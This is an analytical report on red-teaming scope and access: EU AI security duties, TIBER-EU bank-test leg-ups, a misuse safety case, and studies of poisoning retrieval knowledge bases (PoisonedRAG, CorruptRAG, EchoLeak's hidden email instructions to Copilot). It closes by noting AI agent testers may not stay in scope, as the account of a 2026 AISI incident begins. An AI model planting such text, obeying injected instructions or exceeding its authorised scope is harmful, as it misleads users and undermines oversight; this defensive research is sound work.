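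A company that signs the code must set a "Security Goal" naming the attackers it intends to stop. These must include outsiders who do not work for a state, insiders, and any other attackers the company expects. The code does not use RAND's levels, and a company that did not expect a state to attack it could set a goal close to OC3. It then has to check its defences through:

- frequent red teaming of its network and physical access controls
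- regular outside security reviews, if its own expertise is inadequate
- bug bounties for systems that the public can reach
- periodic integrity testing of personnel

The first three apply "as appropriate" to the risk, and a company may substitute other measures that achieve the same objectives. The code does not set a red team's budget, starting position or permitted methods, so a company could run frequent red-team tests under very restrictive rules. Bug bounties would not make up for this, since several leading companies' programmes forbid testers to deceive employees or access confidential data. The duties also do not cover models less capable than one whose weights anyone can download.

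Signatories must explain to the EU's AI Office how their measures meet their goal, including how far they follow guidance such as RAND's 2024 report. They must also supply any available reports from outside security reviews, as far as confidentiality agreements allow. If a company learns that one of its models is involved in a serious security breach, such as the theft of the model's weights, it must send the Office an initial report within five days.

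Companies' own frameworks also create security duties. RAND observed in 2024 that the voluntary policies of developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI matched security requirements to a model's capabilities, often by naming the kinds of attacker the company should be able to stop. The policies did not yet set out concrete security measures. The code now requires signatories to give a high-level description in their frameworks of the measures they would need at each level of risk. Such a description could name an attacker without explaining how a red team would check that the defences work.

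Developers seem to have said more about their defences than about attempts to break them. In October 2023, OpenAI said it was investing in safeguards against insider threats and did not distribute the weights of its unreleased models beyond itself and Microsoft, according to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*. The statement included no test results. A 2026 follow-up by RAND, about protecting the research ideas behind models, suggests that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the measures for RAND's lower security levels, though outsiders can confirm little about this.

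### The costs of realism

#### Staff

The usual objections to deceiving employees apply here, but a frontier company's staff also help defend it. RAND cites a US Defense Department report on employees convicted of taking data from their employers. In almost 40% of cases, other people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. A company therefore needs to know whether its employees would report a suspicious approach, and RAND suggests that the security team make such approaches to find out. As with the helpdesk's approvers, the company could warn everyone in advance and keep names out of the test report.

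Staged bribery is harder to justify. Suppose a tester poses as a recruiter and offers an engineer $50,000 for a file. An engineer who plays along to gather evidence might look guilty, and one who is tempted may be in debt or under pressure at home. RAND says it is unclear how well integrity tests predict behaviour, although some kinds have deterred misconduct. A safer option is to have an employee who knows about the test play the corrupt insider. This would show how much a bribed engineer could steal, though not how likely anyone is to take a bribe.

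An employer can't authorise every route of attack that passes through its staff. The breach of the password company LastPass began with an old flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer. LastPass could not have authorised a red team to attack that computer because the employee owned it, so the testers would have needed a login from the company instead.

#### Live systems

As with the helpdesk assistant, a replica is safer to attack than the live system, but it will probably leave out the careless settings and forgotten copies of the weights that a thief would look for. Testing the real network could spoil an expensive training run, and any malware that the testers leave behind could help a real intruder.

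A further difficulty is that RAND advises that, at Security Level 4, third parties should never have access to the weights or the protected environment around them, but also that a team should begin some tests inside that environment. Outsiders could attack the live network up to the edge of the protected environment, while the company's own staff test inside it. Alternatively, outsiders could attack the protected environment freely before the company loads any real weights into it, although the company would have to test again after any major change.

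#### Secrecy about results

An attacker could use the full report of a successful test to steal the weights, so the company has good reason to keep it secret. RAND recommends treating significant details of the security system as sensitive from Level 4 upwards. But if the company publishes nothing, outsiders can't tell a demanding test from a token one. In their proposals for auditing AI companies, Gekker and colleagues argue that proprietary concerns should not limit what assessors examine. They suggest using assessors with security clearance and giving different readers different amounts of detail. A RAND study of how high-risk industries such as nuclear power and chemicals enforce security standards also treats verification as essential.

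A company could publish the level of attacker its testers imitated, the methods it allowed, how long they worked and whether they tested again after the company fixed the problems they found. A thief would gain little from learning that the testers had six months and could phone employees. A list of what the company excluded from the test is more sensitive, because it might point to weaknesses nobody has looked for. The company could give that list and the routes the testers found to the weights only to the AI Office.

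## Access granted to testers in advance: European bank tests and an AI safety case

Testers were already starting some tests from inside a network in 2008, when NIST described the practice. Some of the most detailed public rules for granting testers this kind of access now come from European banking. In May 2018, the European Central Bank (ECB) published TIBER-EU (Threat Intelligence-Based Ethical Red Teaming). It was the first EU-wide framework of its kind, according to the *TIBER MT and DORA TLPT MT National Implementation Document* (2025), a guide from Malta's financial regulator, the MFSA.

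National authorities could choose whether to adopt TIBER-EU. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has since required many large banks, payment companies, exchanges and insurers to undergo similar tests at least once every three years. The ECB is the testing authority for the most significant banks and uses TIBER-EU for their tests, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Cybersecurity ECB issues TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide* (2025). The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets the detailed binding requirements. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), revised to match DORA, is a handbook for meeting them.

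### How a bank test runs

The testers attack the bank's live systems and try to reach "flags", targets agreed in advance, such as confidential data in a payment system. A small control team of bank staff manages the test, and test managers from the authority supervise it. The bank's defenders don't know about it. According to the ECB's *TIBER-EU Control Team Guidance* (2025), if the control team improperly tells them, the authority may withhold the attestation that the test met the requirements.

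Preparation takes up to six months. An outside intelligence firm then spends about four weeks studying who might attack the bank and how, and the head of the control team chooses at least three scenarios. The testers write a plan for carrying them out, which the control team and the authority must approve. The active test then begins and must last at least 12 weeks. In each scenario, the testers have to get into the bank's systems, move through them to the flag, and get out.

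### What a leg-up is and who can grant it

The European Commission defines a leg-up as assistance or information that the control team gives testers who "are not able to advance on their own" and have no other reasonable way to continue. A shortage of time or resources is a sufficient reason. A leg-up might be a list of the systems worth attacking, an ordinary employee's account or a connection to the internal network.

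The parties agree on most leg-ups before the attack starts. The testers' plan has to list the ones they may need, with deadlines for providing them. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Red Team Test Plan Guidance* (2025) adds that the plan should name the person responsible for granting each one and the procedure for requesting it. If the testers miss a milestone, the control team can provide the agreed help without a long discussion. If they need help that nobody foresaw, both the control team and the test managers have to approve it.

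The ECB advises against giving testers direct access to a flag or switching off security controls for them. Norges Bank, Norway's central bank, explains why in its *TIBER-NO Leg-Up Guidance* (2023): a bank learns nothing more once it has handed over the flag, and a test with the controls off no longer reflects its real defences. The guidance also favours giving testers information over giving them access, because information helps them less. *Leg-ups in TIBER testing*, by the security company mnemonic, recommends giving the minimum help needed to move the scenario forward.

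An access leg-up also has to look ordinary, or the defenders' reaction to it could distort the result. Norges Bank warns that defenders who notice something odd about a new account may watch it unusually closely, or ignore it because they take it for a test account.

The testers must list every leg-up in their report, and the bank must list them in its summary for the authority. But the attestation doesn't have to mention them. Its required contents include the dates, the functions tested and the length of the active phase. Someone who saw only the attestation could not tell whether the testers had broken in or the bank had let them in. The ECB reduces this problem by having banks send the summary with the attestation when they share results with authorities that took no part in the test.

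### What testers may do to employees

The European Commission forbids testers to change data or systems in an uncontrolled way or to deliberately interrupt critical functions. Without authorisation, they also may not destroy equipment, attack systems outside the scope, or disclose results. None of these bans covers how testers treat employees. The ECB partly addresses this by asking for contracts that also rule out blackmail and threatening or bribing employees.

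Testers may otherwise deceive employees. The European Commission includes exploiting staff through social engineering in its description of an attack and requires outside testers to be skilled at it. The plan must set "ethical boundaries for social engineering", but under the regulation each bank and its testers decide where those boundaries lie, for example whether a false message about redundancies goes too far. TIBER-EU also requires the plan to explain how the testers will protect people's privacy.

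The sample rules for testing an AI assistant put deception of staff out of scope, but a bank test is meant to examine people, procedures and technology together, so excluding staff would undermine its purpose. The ECB notes that the bank's full consent will ease many legal concerns, but that consent doesn't answer the objection that employees haven't agreed to be deceived.

### Reasons for letting testers in

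The ECB argues that real attackers may have months to prepare and don't face the testers' legal and ethical limits. The testers have to fit at least three scenarios into twelve weeks. If they run three one after another, each gets about four weeks. They can run several at once, but a small team would then have to divide its attention.

Losing those weeks matters because the next test may be three years away. Suppose a team has a one-in-ten chance of getting into a bank unaided, and the bank tests every three years. Without leg-ups, the bank would wait 30 years on average for a test that reached its internal defences. Until then, it would know little about whether an intruder could get from an ordinary employee's computer to the payment system.

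Banks also give testers leg-ups on the assumption that an attacker will eventually get in. Norges Bank describes an "accomplice clicker", a member of the control team who knowingly runs the testers' software on a work computer, in place of an employee who might have been fooled by a deceptive message. If each message has a 2% chance of fooling its recipient, testers who send 20 have about a 33% chance of at least one success, while a criminal who sends 200 has about a 98% chance. These figures exaggerate the danger because they treat the messages as independent, when one employee's report may lead the bank to block the rest. Even so, a large bank would be unwise to assume that no employee will ever be fooled.

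The Norwegian guidance allows testers this leg-up if their messages failed because employees didn't cooperate, but not if a technical control blocked the software. This condition is sensible because the helper then substitutes for an employee's mistake, and the bank's technical defences still get a fair test.

Ethics is another reason to give testers access. They may not bribe an employee to connect a device to the network, but a member of the control team can connect one for them. Similarly, in a test of weight theft, an employee who knows about the test plays the corrupt insider.

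Leg-ups only partly spare staff from deception. In the Norwegian example, the accomplice steps in only after testers have repeatedly tried and failed to deceive employees. To protect staff from deception entirely, a company has to grant the access at the start. Norges Bank allows this in insider scenarios, where testers begin with an account inside the network.

### Does a leg-up skip the best defence?

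A critic could reply that keeping intruders out stops most attacks, and that giving testers access removes this defence from the test. The official texts partly support this objection. Norges Bank acknowledges that access leg-ups usually bypass the entry phase completely. The ECB says testers may get stuck because they have run out of time or because the bank "has been successful in protecting itself". In the second case, testers need the leg-up because the bank defended itself well, but a careless summary could omit that success and mention only that the testers reached the payment system.

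Testers who are given access in advance should report their findings as conditional on that access. Suppose testers who start with an employee's account reach the payment system in 80% of attempts, and an outsider has a 5% chance of getting such an account. The outsider's overall chance of reaching the payment system is 0.05 × 0.8, or 4%. A test that starts with the account already granted (a "leg-up") measures only the 80%. A manager who took that figure for the risk from outsiders would overstate it twentyfold, and might spend money on the internal network that would do more good elsewhere. The 80% figure is right for a dishonest employee who already has an account, because that person doesn't need to get past the outer defences.

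The bank rules support this kind of reporting. Testers normally try to get in before they receive help, known as a leg-up, and their report must list both the leg-ups and the attack paths that failed. Readers can then see, for example, that the outer defences held for five weeks. Norges Bank says that recording leg-ups helps a bank put the results in context and decide what to repair first. TIBER-EU has no pass mark, so a bank has less reason to protect its score by refusing to help testers.

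But conditional reporting doesn't show how likely the condition is. The judgement that an attacker would have got in eventually usually comes from the people running the test, who may be wrong. When a company grants access on the first day, as it might for the helpdesk assistant, the report contains no evidence about whether an attacker would have gained it.

### Generous access in an AI safety case

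If testers fail even after being given access, the result is easier to interpret, because an outsider who first has to break in is unlikely to do better than a competent team that started inside. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) applies similar reasoning to AI. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is below a stated level. This one concerns a hypothetical AI assistant that could help people cause large-scale harm if it had no safeguards.

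The modeled attackers are novices, each with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. A red team tries to get the assistant to answer a set of harmful requests, and the developer records how many requests each tester gets answered and how long it takes. The developer then feeds the results into a model that estimates how many novices would put in that much effort and how likely they would be to succeed.

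Clymer and colleagues want the testers to have "equal or greater affordances" than the novices, meaning at least the same opportunities and resources. Testers can send the assistant any input they like and take the requests in any order. They should also be more competent on average than the novices, with competitive resources and good reason to try hard. If such people need 100 hours to get past the safeguards, a typical novice would probably need at least as long. The test is therefore more likely to underestimate the safeguards' strength than to overestimate it.

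The value of a result therefore depends on how the testers' access compares with the attacker's.

| Testers' access | If the testers succeed | If the testers fail |
|---|---|---|
| Less than the attacker's | The attacker could probably succeed too | Weak evidence of safety |
| More than the attacker's | The attacker might still fail | Stronger evidence of safety |

Generous access is useful when a developer wants to show that a system is safe, but a tester who wants to prove that a weakness is serious does better with restricted access. A leg-up in a bank test is meant to fall between the two, because it should give testers only what a real attacker could have obtained.

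#### Putting a price on the skipped defence

Clymer and colleagues also answer the objection about skipped defences more precisely. Their imaginary developer bans users who keep making suspicious requests and checks identities so that banned users can't easily open new accounts. If it banned the testers too, they would spend less time looking for weaknesses and the results would be more erratic. In the main test, the developer therefore leaves the testers' accounts open, tells them whenever they would have been banned, and adds time to their score.

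A separate red team measures how much time to add for each lost account by trying to get past the identity checks. Suppose a tester works for ten hours and would have lost three accounts, and the second team finds that replacing an account takes eight hours. The tester's adjusted time is then 10 + (3 × 8) = 34 hours. The tester still has a reason to avoid bans, because each one worsens the score.

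Leaving the accounts open works much like a leg-up, except that the developer measures the effect of the defence it has set aside and includes it in the result. Bank testers could do the same by recording how long an attacker would probably have needed to obtain each leg-up. The estimates would be rough, especially for methods that no tester may legally try. Clymer and colleagues accept that the developer may have to rely on expert judgement for such methods.

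#### Where the argument is weaker

Giving testers the same access as attackers doesn't make them equally capable. A developer whose testers outperform novices may still learn little about what skilled criminals could do, let alone the state-backed groups at the top of RAND's scale. The model also has to behave in the test as it would with real users, which is harder to ensure now that models often recognise when they are being tested.

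The number of people trying also matters. Suppose each novice has a one-in-1,000 chance of stumbling on a quick way past the safeguards. If 10,000 novices try, about ten will find one, while a team of 20 with the same chance would probably find none. Even if the testers are more skilled than the average novice, they may miss a method that one of the novices finds by luck.

Clymer and colleagues respond by having the developer keep testing after release. The red team can include bounty hunters, and it watches social media and black markets for new methods. The developer must act before the estimated risk passes the agreed limit. Their example allows one month for this, a figure they call arbitrary, so a real developer would have to show that it could find and fix a problem that quickly.

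## Planting a document in the knowledge base

A red team testing the helpdesk assistant may need only one foothold, a page in the company wiki. Most academic research on poisoned knowledge bases assumes the same kind of access. Researchers add false text to the knowledge base and measure how often the model repeats it, but they don't test how an attacker would get it in.

### The PoisonedRAG experiment

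*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2025) set the pattern for this research. Its attacker picks a question and a false answer, such as "Tim Cook" for "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?", and wants the system to give that answer to anyone who asks. The attacker can add a few texts to the knowledge base but can't read its existing texts, query the language model or see the model's weights.

The researchers tried two versions of the attack. In the black-box version, the attacker also knows nothing about the retriever, the software that turns texts into embeddings and picks the closest matches. In the white-box version, the attacker has the retriever's weights, which is realistic when a company uses a free public retriever, as the helpdesk company does.

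A planted text works only if the search picks it out of millions of others and the model gives the false answer after reading it. A text that merely repeats the question will rank very high in the search but won't steer the answer, so Zou and colleagues built each text from two parts. One is an AI-written passage of about 30 words that presents the false answer as fact. The other makes the text resemble the question, and in the black-box version it is the question itself.

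The attack works best when the planted text contains both the question and the false passage. In one set of tests, text with the question alone reached the model every time but produced the false answer only 3% of the time. Text with the false passage alone succeeded 69% of the time, because the search retrieved about half of the planted texts. Text with both succeeded 97% of the time.

The main experiment used three public collections of questions, each with its own knowledge base. The researchers chose 100 questions with definite answers from each collection and planted five texts for each question. The system gave the model the five texts that best matched each question.

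| Collection | Source of the knowledge base | Number of texts | Black-box success across eight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Wikipedia | 2,681,468 | 88–97% |
| HotpotQA | Wikipedia | 5,233,329 | 93–99% |
| MS-MARCO | Web pages | 8,841,823 | 89–96% |

A larger knowledge base did not stop the attack. When the researchers built a chatbot on 21 million Wikipedia passages, the black-box attack still succeeded at least 94% of the time. Almost all of those passages were unrelated to the question, so they did not displace the planted texts from the top five.

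Zou and colleagues also asked 1,000 unrelated questions. The black-box texts turned up in the search results for 0.3% of them and changed none of the answers. A page about phones that testers plant is therefore unlikely to spoil answers about holiday pay, but people who ask about other subjects also won't notice a real attack.

Several simple defences did poorly. Rewording the user's question before the search cut the attack's success rate on Natural Questions only from 97% to 87%. Removing duplicate texts made no difference, because the AI model had written each planted text differently. Retrieving 50 passages for each question instead of five lowered the success rate on HotpotQA to 41%, but required much more computation.

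### Who could plant the text

Zou and colleagues give three reasons for thinking that an attacker could get a text into the knowledge base:

- **Editable public sources.** If the knowledge base comes from Wikipedia, the attacker can edit Wikipedia. The researchers cite an earlier study's conservative estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of its documents.
- **The attacker's own websites.** If the knowledge base comes from the wider internet, the attacker can post fake news or run a malicious site.
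- **Insiders.** Someone inside a company can add texts to its private knowledge base.

Only the insider route applies directly to the helpdesk assistant, which searches only the company wiki. An outsider would first have to get an insider's access, for instance by stealing a login.

These reasons show that planting is possible, but the experiment doesn't measure how often it would succeed. Later papers mostly make the same assumption. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, calls it realistic to assume that an attacker can insert documents but can't read or delete existing ones. *ToxicRAG* (2026), which presents an attack with one document per question, is more careful. It describes its set-up as controlled and treats the question of whether any particular system would give an attacker that access as out of scope.

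### The risk as a product

The missing step is easier to see when the whole risk is written as a product:

risk = chance of planting × chance of retrieval once planted × chance that the model follows the text × chance of harm

Suppose an attacker wants the helpdesk assistant to send employees with new phones to a fake login page. All the numbers below are invented. Each step's chance of success assumes that the earlier steps succeeded.

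| | Outsider | Employee who can edit the wiki |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of planting the page | 2% | 100% |
| Chance that the search retrieves it | 80% | 80% |
| Chance that the model follows it | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that the employee who asked enters a password | 25% | 25% |
| Risk for each question asked | 0.2% | 10% |

Planting the page for the testers sets the first factor to one, as a leg-up does in a bank test. The result is then 10% for any attacker, which is fifty times too high for the outsider.

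Rules that keep false answers away from real employees also remove the last factor. Testers can then report only that the assistant gave the false answer 40% of the time, which is the chance of retrieval multiplied by the chance that the model follows the text. *PoisonedRAG* reports success rates of this kind.

The outsider's risk of 0.2% applies to a single question. Suppose 20 employees ask about new phones while the page is up. If each independently had a 10% chance of coming to harm, the chance of at least one victim would be 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. The outsider has to plant the page only once, so the overall risk would be 2% of 88%, or about 1.8%. The true figure would be somewhat lower, because a model that resists the page for one employee will probably resist it for others. Even so, when many people ask about a subject, the overall risk comes close to the chance of planting the page,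 which a test that grants the foothold does not measure.

The four factors also depend on the same document. Commands that make a page more persuasive to the model may alarm a wiki editor, and making the page bland enough to get past the editor may make it less persuasive. Testers who plant a page that no editor would accept could measure a high success rate for an attack that could never happen. They should write one that could plausibly survive whatever review the company has.

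### One text instead of five

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that the *PoisonedRAG* attack works only when planted texts outnumber correct ones in the search results, and that this is often unrealistic. Planting many texts takes more effort and makes detection more likely. They also examined 50 questions from the Natural Questions dataset and found that, without an attack, most had fewer than three relevant passages in the top five results. Five planted texts could displace all of these passages, leaving the model with no correct text.

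CorruptRAG, an attack by Zhang, Chen and colleagues, uses one text per question. The text presents the false answer as the latest information and the correct answer as outdated. One version follows a fixed template, and in the other an AI model rewrites the template as natural prose. The researchers tested both versions on four OpenAI models against *PoisonedRAG*'s black-box attack, which they also limited to one text per question.

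| Collection | PoisonedRAG, one text | CorruptRAG, one text |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 52–69% | 85–97% |
| HotpotQA | 60–83% | 84–98% |
| MS-MARCO | 55–69% | 85–96% |

On Natural Questions, the search found the planted text 98% or 99% of the time for both attacks, so almost all of the difference between them came from how readily the model followed the text. The objection seems slightly overstated, since the older attack still worked more than half the time with a single text. But it is right that using five texts made the original results look more alarming than one text would have.

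CorruptRAG's approach suits a company wiki well because a sentence like "This page replaces the old instructions for moving the login app" is ordinary there, and it makes sense for both employees and models to follow newer instructions over older ones. The attacker needs to know the correct answer in order to dismiss it, but an employee can get it by asking the assistant.

CorruptRAG reduces the number of texts an attacker has to plant from five to one, but it assumes that the attacker can plant that text. Zhang, Chen and colleagues defend the assumption by pointing to sources that anyone can edit, such as Wikipedia and Reddit. Those examples are little evidence that an attacker could add text to a private wiki that requires a login.

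Korn (2026), in *Architecture Matters*, tested the prose version of CorruptRAG on four kinds of RAG system that used the same language model. Korn chose 921 questions for which the search normally found a correct passage, and planted one text for each. Among questions that a system answered correctly without an attack, the attack succeeded 81.9% of the time on an ordinary system, which retrieves ten passages and answers once. It succeeded 24.4% of the time on a "recursive" system, which writes small programs to search a much larger collection of pages on the topic and compare them. Without an attack, both systems answered about 92% of the questions correctly.

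Korn also planted plainly written false passages to see why CorruptRAG did better. In three of the four systems, most of CorruptRAG's advantage came from discrediting other sources, and less from ranking higher in the search. That supports the comparison with *PoisonedRAG*. It also means the helpdesk company can't assume an old test result still holds after it rebuilds the assistant, even if the wiki and the model stay the same.

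A fourth system assigned a separate AI agent to read each passage, and the agents then debated the answer. It gave no answer to 41.4% of questions even when nobody had planted anything, although Korn's version differed from the original design. Few employees would keep using a helpdesk assistant that failed this often, so a test should record how often the assistant answers ordinary questions as well as how often it resists planted passages.

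### Why correct pages matter

*Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 attacks and seven defences under the same conditions. It used five collections of questions and two expanded versions of each, made by adding more texts that contained the correct answers.

| Attack | Natural Questions | With more correct texts | With many more correct texts |
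|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 62% | 11% | 3% |
| CorruptRAG, prose version | 88% | 50% | 20% |

Judging by the retrieval scores, the benchmark planted about five texts per question even for CorruptRAG, so its figures don't show the effect of planting a single text. The added texts helped by taking places in the top five that planted texts would otherwise have filled, and by giving the model correct information to weigh against any planted text that remained. PoisonedRAG's 62% on the original collection is well below the 97% its inventors reported for one of their models. Zhang, Xin and colleagues think the difference is probably due to the language model.

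For the helpdesk assistant, the number of correct pages on the topic seems to matter more than the size of the wiki. If only one page explains how to move the login app, a planted page competes with only that page. A staging copy that leaves out four other pages on the subject would make the attack look stronger than it is, even if the copy contained thousands of pages on other subjects. The company could add correct pages as a defence, but it would have to keep them all up to date, because old pages that contradict new ones would make a claim like CorruptRAG's easier to believe.

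### Between the search and the model

Many commercial systems process documents more than the early experiments did. They commonly add a reranker, a second model that reads the question with each passage and reorders the search results by relevance. The assistant then passes only the top few to the language model.

Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, added a reranker trained only on ordinary documents. On Natural Questions, it cut the success rate of PoisonedRAG's black-box attack from 73% to 35%, that of CorruptRAG's prose version from 85% to 27%, and that of CorruptRAG's template version from 86% to 3%. The researchers also attached the user's question to every passage before reranking, so that planted texts no longer gained an advantage by including the question. A company that installs a reranker without this step might get less protection.

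Yang and colleagues then designed an attack to get past the reranker. It uses more natural writing and, if the attacker has the reranker's weights, changes about 1% of the text to raise the document's rank. They report that it works well even with a single document. Testers who try only attacks published before the reranker may therefore give the company too much confidence in the reranker.

Splitting documents into passages can also weaken an attack. In *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, Nie, Li and colleagues (2026) cut poisoned documents into small pieces and found that even the best piece typically kept only about a third of the whole document's similarity to the question. They, too, designed an attack that survives splitting, by making each piece persuasive on its own. Splitting probably matters most for long documents, since the original PoisonedRAG texts were short enough to fit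 into a single passage.

Some experiments have skipped the search by giving the altered document directly to the model, which assumes that the document is certain to be both planted and retrieved. To measure the effect of skipping the search, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can It Reach the Generator?*, tested seven attacks meant to make an AI shopping assistant recommend a particular product. They ran each attack first with the altered product page already in front of the model, and then through a complete system with a search and a reranker.

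The search failed to return about one in five altered pages. One attack added a fixed instruction to the model to the page. Its success rate fell from about 44% to 15% in the complete system, largely because the added text made the page a poorer match for the customer's request. Three attacks that used random-looking strings of text succeeded less than 2% of the time. Three that used persuasive text written by an AI model still succeeded between 40% and 54% of the time, and one of them did slightly better in the complete system because its text repeated the customer's request.

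The researchers had chosen pages near the bottom of the results, which are the most likely to drop out. When they started with pages ranked sixth instead of tenth, 88.5% got through the search. The share lost therefore depends on a page's starting rank, but the experiment is a strong reason to leave the search on during a test. The helpdesk company can give its testers a page in the wiki without guaranteeing that the assistant will read it.

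Yin and colleagues also tested software that screens documents for hidden instructions. Three ready-made products missed nearly all instances of the two most effective attacks. A version the researchers trained on examples of these attacks caught nearly all of them, but when about one document in ten was malicious, roughly 30% of its warnings were false alarms. Someone at the company would have to check the warnings, or the company would lose some legitimate documents.

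### Deciding whether the model followed the text

Researchers often count an attack as successful if the false answer appears anywhere in the response. This method would count "One page says to use this login site, but it contradicts the official instructions, so don't" as a success. Zou and colleagues checked the method by reading the answers themselves and got similar results, with differences of up to eight percentage points. But they had planted five texts per question, so the model often had little correct information to weigh against the false answer.

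Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, found a much bigger gap between how often the false answer appeared and how often the response endorsed it. They planted a single text for each of 100 HotpotQA questions. The false answer appeared in 60 responses, but an AI judge found that only 35 endorsed it, with another nine unclear. With TrustRAG, a defence that filters the passages and tries to resolve conflicts between them, the false answer still appeared in 60 responses, but the judge found that only 11 endorsed it. Counting appearances alone would have suggested that the defence had no effect.

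A total can also hide changes in both directions. By the simple count, TrustRAG removed the false answer from 20 responses and introduced it into 20 others. Dahal and Xiong read all 40 pairs and confirmed 16 of the improvements but only six of the new failures. Those six were questions the model would have handled safely if TrustRAG had not misled it. In the other 14, the model had mentioned the false answer while questioning or rejecting it.

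Two of their other results affect how to design a test. Telling the model to be cautious about unreliable evidence raised the number of responses that endorsed the false answer from 35 to 61. The model was fairly small and old, so a newer one might respond better, but the helpdesk company shouldn't assume that a warning in the standing instructions helps until somebody has tried it. A detector that looked for unusual search scores caught 59 of 60 successful attacks when one of the five retrieved passages was false, but none when all five were. A company that tested this detector with only one planted page could badly overrate it.

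### How outside text reaches real systems

Whether it is fair to grant testers a planted document depends on who can normally add one. In 2025, researchers at Aim Labs showed that almost anyone could add one to the material read by Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant that uses employees' emails and files. *EchoLeak* (2025) analyses the flaw. An outsider with no access to Copilot or the company sent an employee an email containing hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot for sensitive information, Copilot could retrieve the email along with the company's own documents and leak private data to the outsider through its reply, without the employee clicking on anything.

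The attacker in this case wanted to steal data rather than spread a false answer, but the same four factors apply. Planting was easy because an email address is public or easy to guess. Copilot had a filter to detect hidden instructions, which should have lowered the chance that the model followed them. Copilot also removed some outside links and restricted what the employee's browser could load, which should have lowered the chance of harm. All these defences operated after the email had arrived.

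Anyone who knows an employee's address can email them, so a company testing an email assistant loses little realism by letting the testers start with a message already in an employee's inbox. The test could be even more realistic if the testers sent the message from an outside account, where the normal spam filters might stop it. Letting them start with a planted wiki page assumes more, because an outsider usually needs more than an address to publish one.

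Private systems may also take in text from more places than their owners remember. *A corrective agentic hybrid RAG and an operations-grounded evaluation* (2026) describes a working assistant at a scientific facility whose index draws on work requests, wiki pages, Teams conversations and other sources. Once a day, software compares each record with its previous version and copies any changes into the index, without checking whether the new text is true. Unless something else checks the records, anyone who can file a work request could probably get text into the index by the next day.

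The facility's developers added its wiki and downtime records to the live index after finalizing the set of documents for their evaluation. That was fine for measuring answer quality rather than security, but a red team that tested the earlier index would have missed both sources. Whenever a company adds a source, it should compare the live system with the list of sources in its test report.

An attacker might also bypass the wiki and write directly to the search index, where wiki editors would not see the added text. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) points out that a retrieval library such as FAISS, which many RAG systems use to find similar texts, does not track who owns a document or who may add one, so the surrounding system has to control that. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), several early databases for storing embeddings had no login. The same work recommends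 checking the index like any other store of sensitive data, including its logins, permissions, encryption, audit records and backups.

Possible routes into a broader version of the helpdesk assistant might look like this:

| Route | Who could add text | What a granted document may skip |
|---|---|---|
| Wiki page | Employees with editing rights | An editor's approval |
| Support ticket | Any employee, and perhaps customers | Sorting by support staff |
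| Email | Anyone with the address | Spam and malware filters |
| Public web page | Whoever runs or can edit the site | The company's list of approved sites |
| Search index | Administrators, or anyone on the network if it has no login | Every check on the original documents |

Review doesn't always stop a planted text. *Factual Yet One-Sided* (2026) studies texts meant to change a model's position by presenting only true statements that support one side of an argument. It lists web crawling, user uploads and automated data pipelines as ways to plant such texts. An editor at the helpdesk company who checks pages for errors would find none in a page that lists only the advantages of one password manager, even if the product's manufacturer had paid an employee to write it.

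### What the report should state

A report on a planted-document test should first state who could have written to the knowledge base. "An insider" is too vague, because the helpdesk company may have 5,000 employees who can read the wiki, 300 who can edit it and four who can write directly to the index. If the testers used an ordinary editor's account, the result applies to those 300 people and to anyone who steals one of their logins.

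The testers also need to report how they planted the document. A page they published through the wiki's normal form was split and indexed like any other page, but one that an engineer inserted into the index skipped that process and might have kept an unusual length or format that the process would have changed. If the testers gave the text straight to the model, they should state that the test did not measure retrieval.

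The report should name every review that the testers bypassed. If new pages normally need an editor's approval, the company can test that step separately by submitting similar pages and counting how many are accepted. It should warn the editors first, as with the support workers who approve password resets. If the editors reject nine out of ten pages, even an employee with an account has about a 10% chance of planting one, although the warning may make the editors stricter than usual. If the wiki has no review, the report should state that too, because the assumed foothold then skips very few steps for anyone who can already edit.

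The experiments suggest some further details that readers need in order to interpret the result:

- how many texts the testers planted for each question, and how many correct pages on the subject the wiki already had
- whether the search, the reranker and any filters were on
- how many times the search retrieved the text, and how many times the model then followed it
- whether "followed" means that the response endorsed the false answer or only mentioned it
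- how the assistant answered the same questions before the testers planted anything

It is useful to count how often the search retrieves the planted page separately from how often the model follows its text, because the two problems need different fixes. If the search nearly always retrieves the page but the model usually rejects the text, the company may gain more from controlling who can edit the wiki than from replacing the model.

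For the helpdesk assistant, using the invented figures from earlier, the main finding could read:

The testers used an ordinary editor's account to publish one false page in a copy of the wiki. On the live wiki, an editor must approve a page like this, but the test skipped that step. The copy also contained all three correct pages on the subject. The assistant retrieved the false page for 40 of 50 questions and endorsed its instructions in 20 answers. The test did not measure whether an outsider could obtain an editor's account, whether an editor would have approved the page, or whether employees would have followed the instructions.

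## When the tester is an AI agent

Rules of engagement work partly because human testers have reasons to follow them. A tester who attacks the wrong company may lose a job or face prosecution, and most would ask before doing something the agreement doesn't mention. An AI agent is software in which a model plans and carries out a long series of actions with little human help. It has no job or liberty to lose, so whether it stays in scope depends on its training, its instructions and the technical limits around it. Published red-teaming instructions often set no limits on method, and this omission matters more with an AI agent because it may not limit itself.

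### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, was comparing two cyber ranges (simulated networks for practising attacks). According to its *Incident Report*, AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times, each time asking an agent to solve a security challenge such as finding a protected piece of data. AISI used Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 in 43 runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 35.

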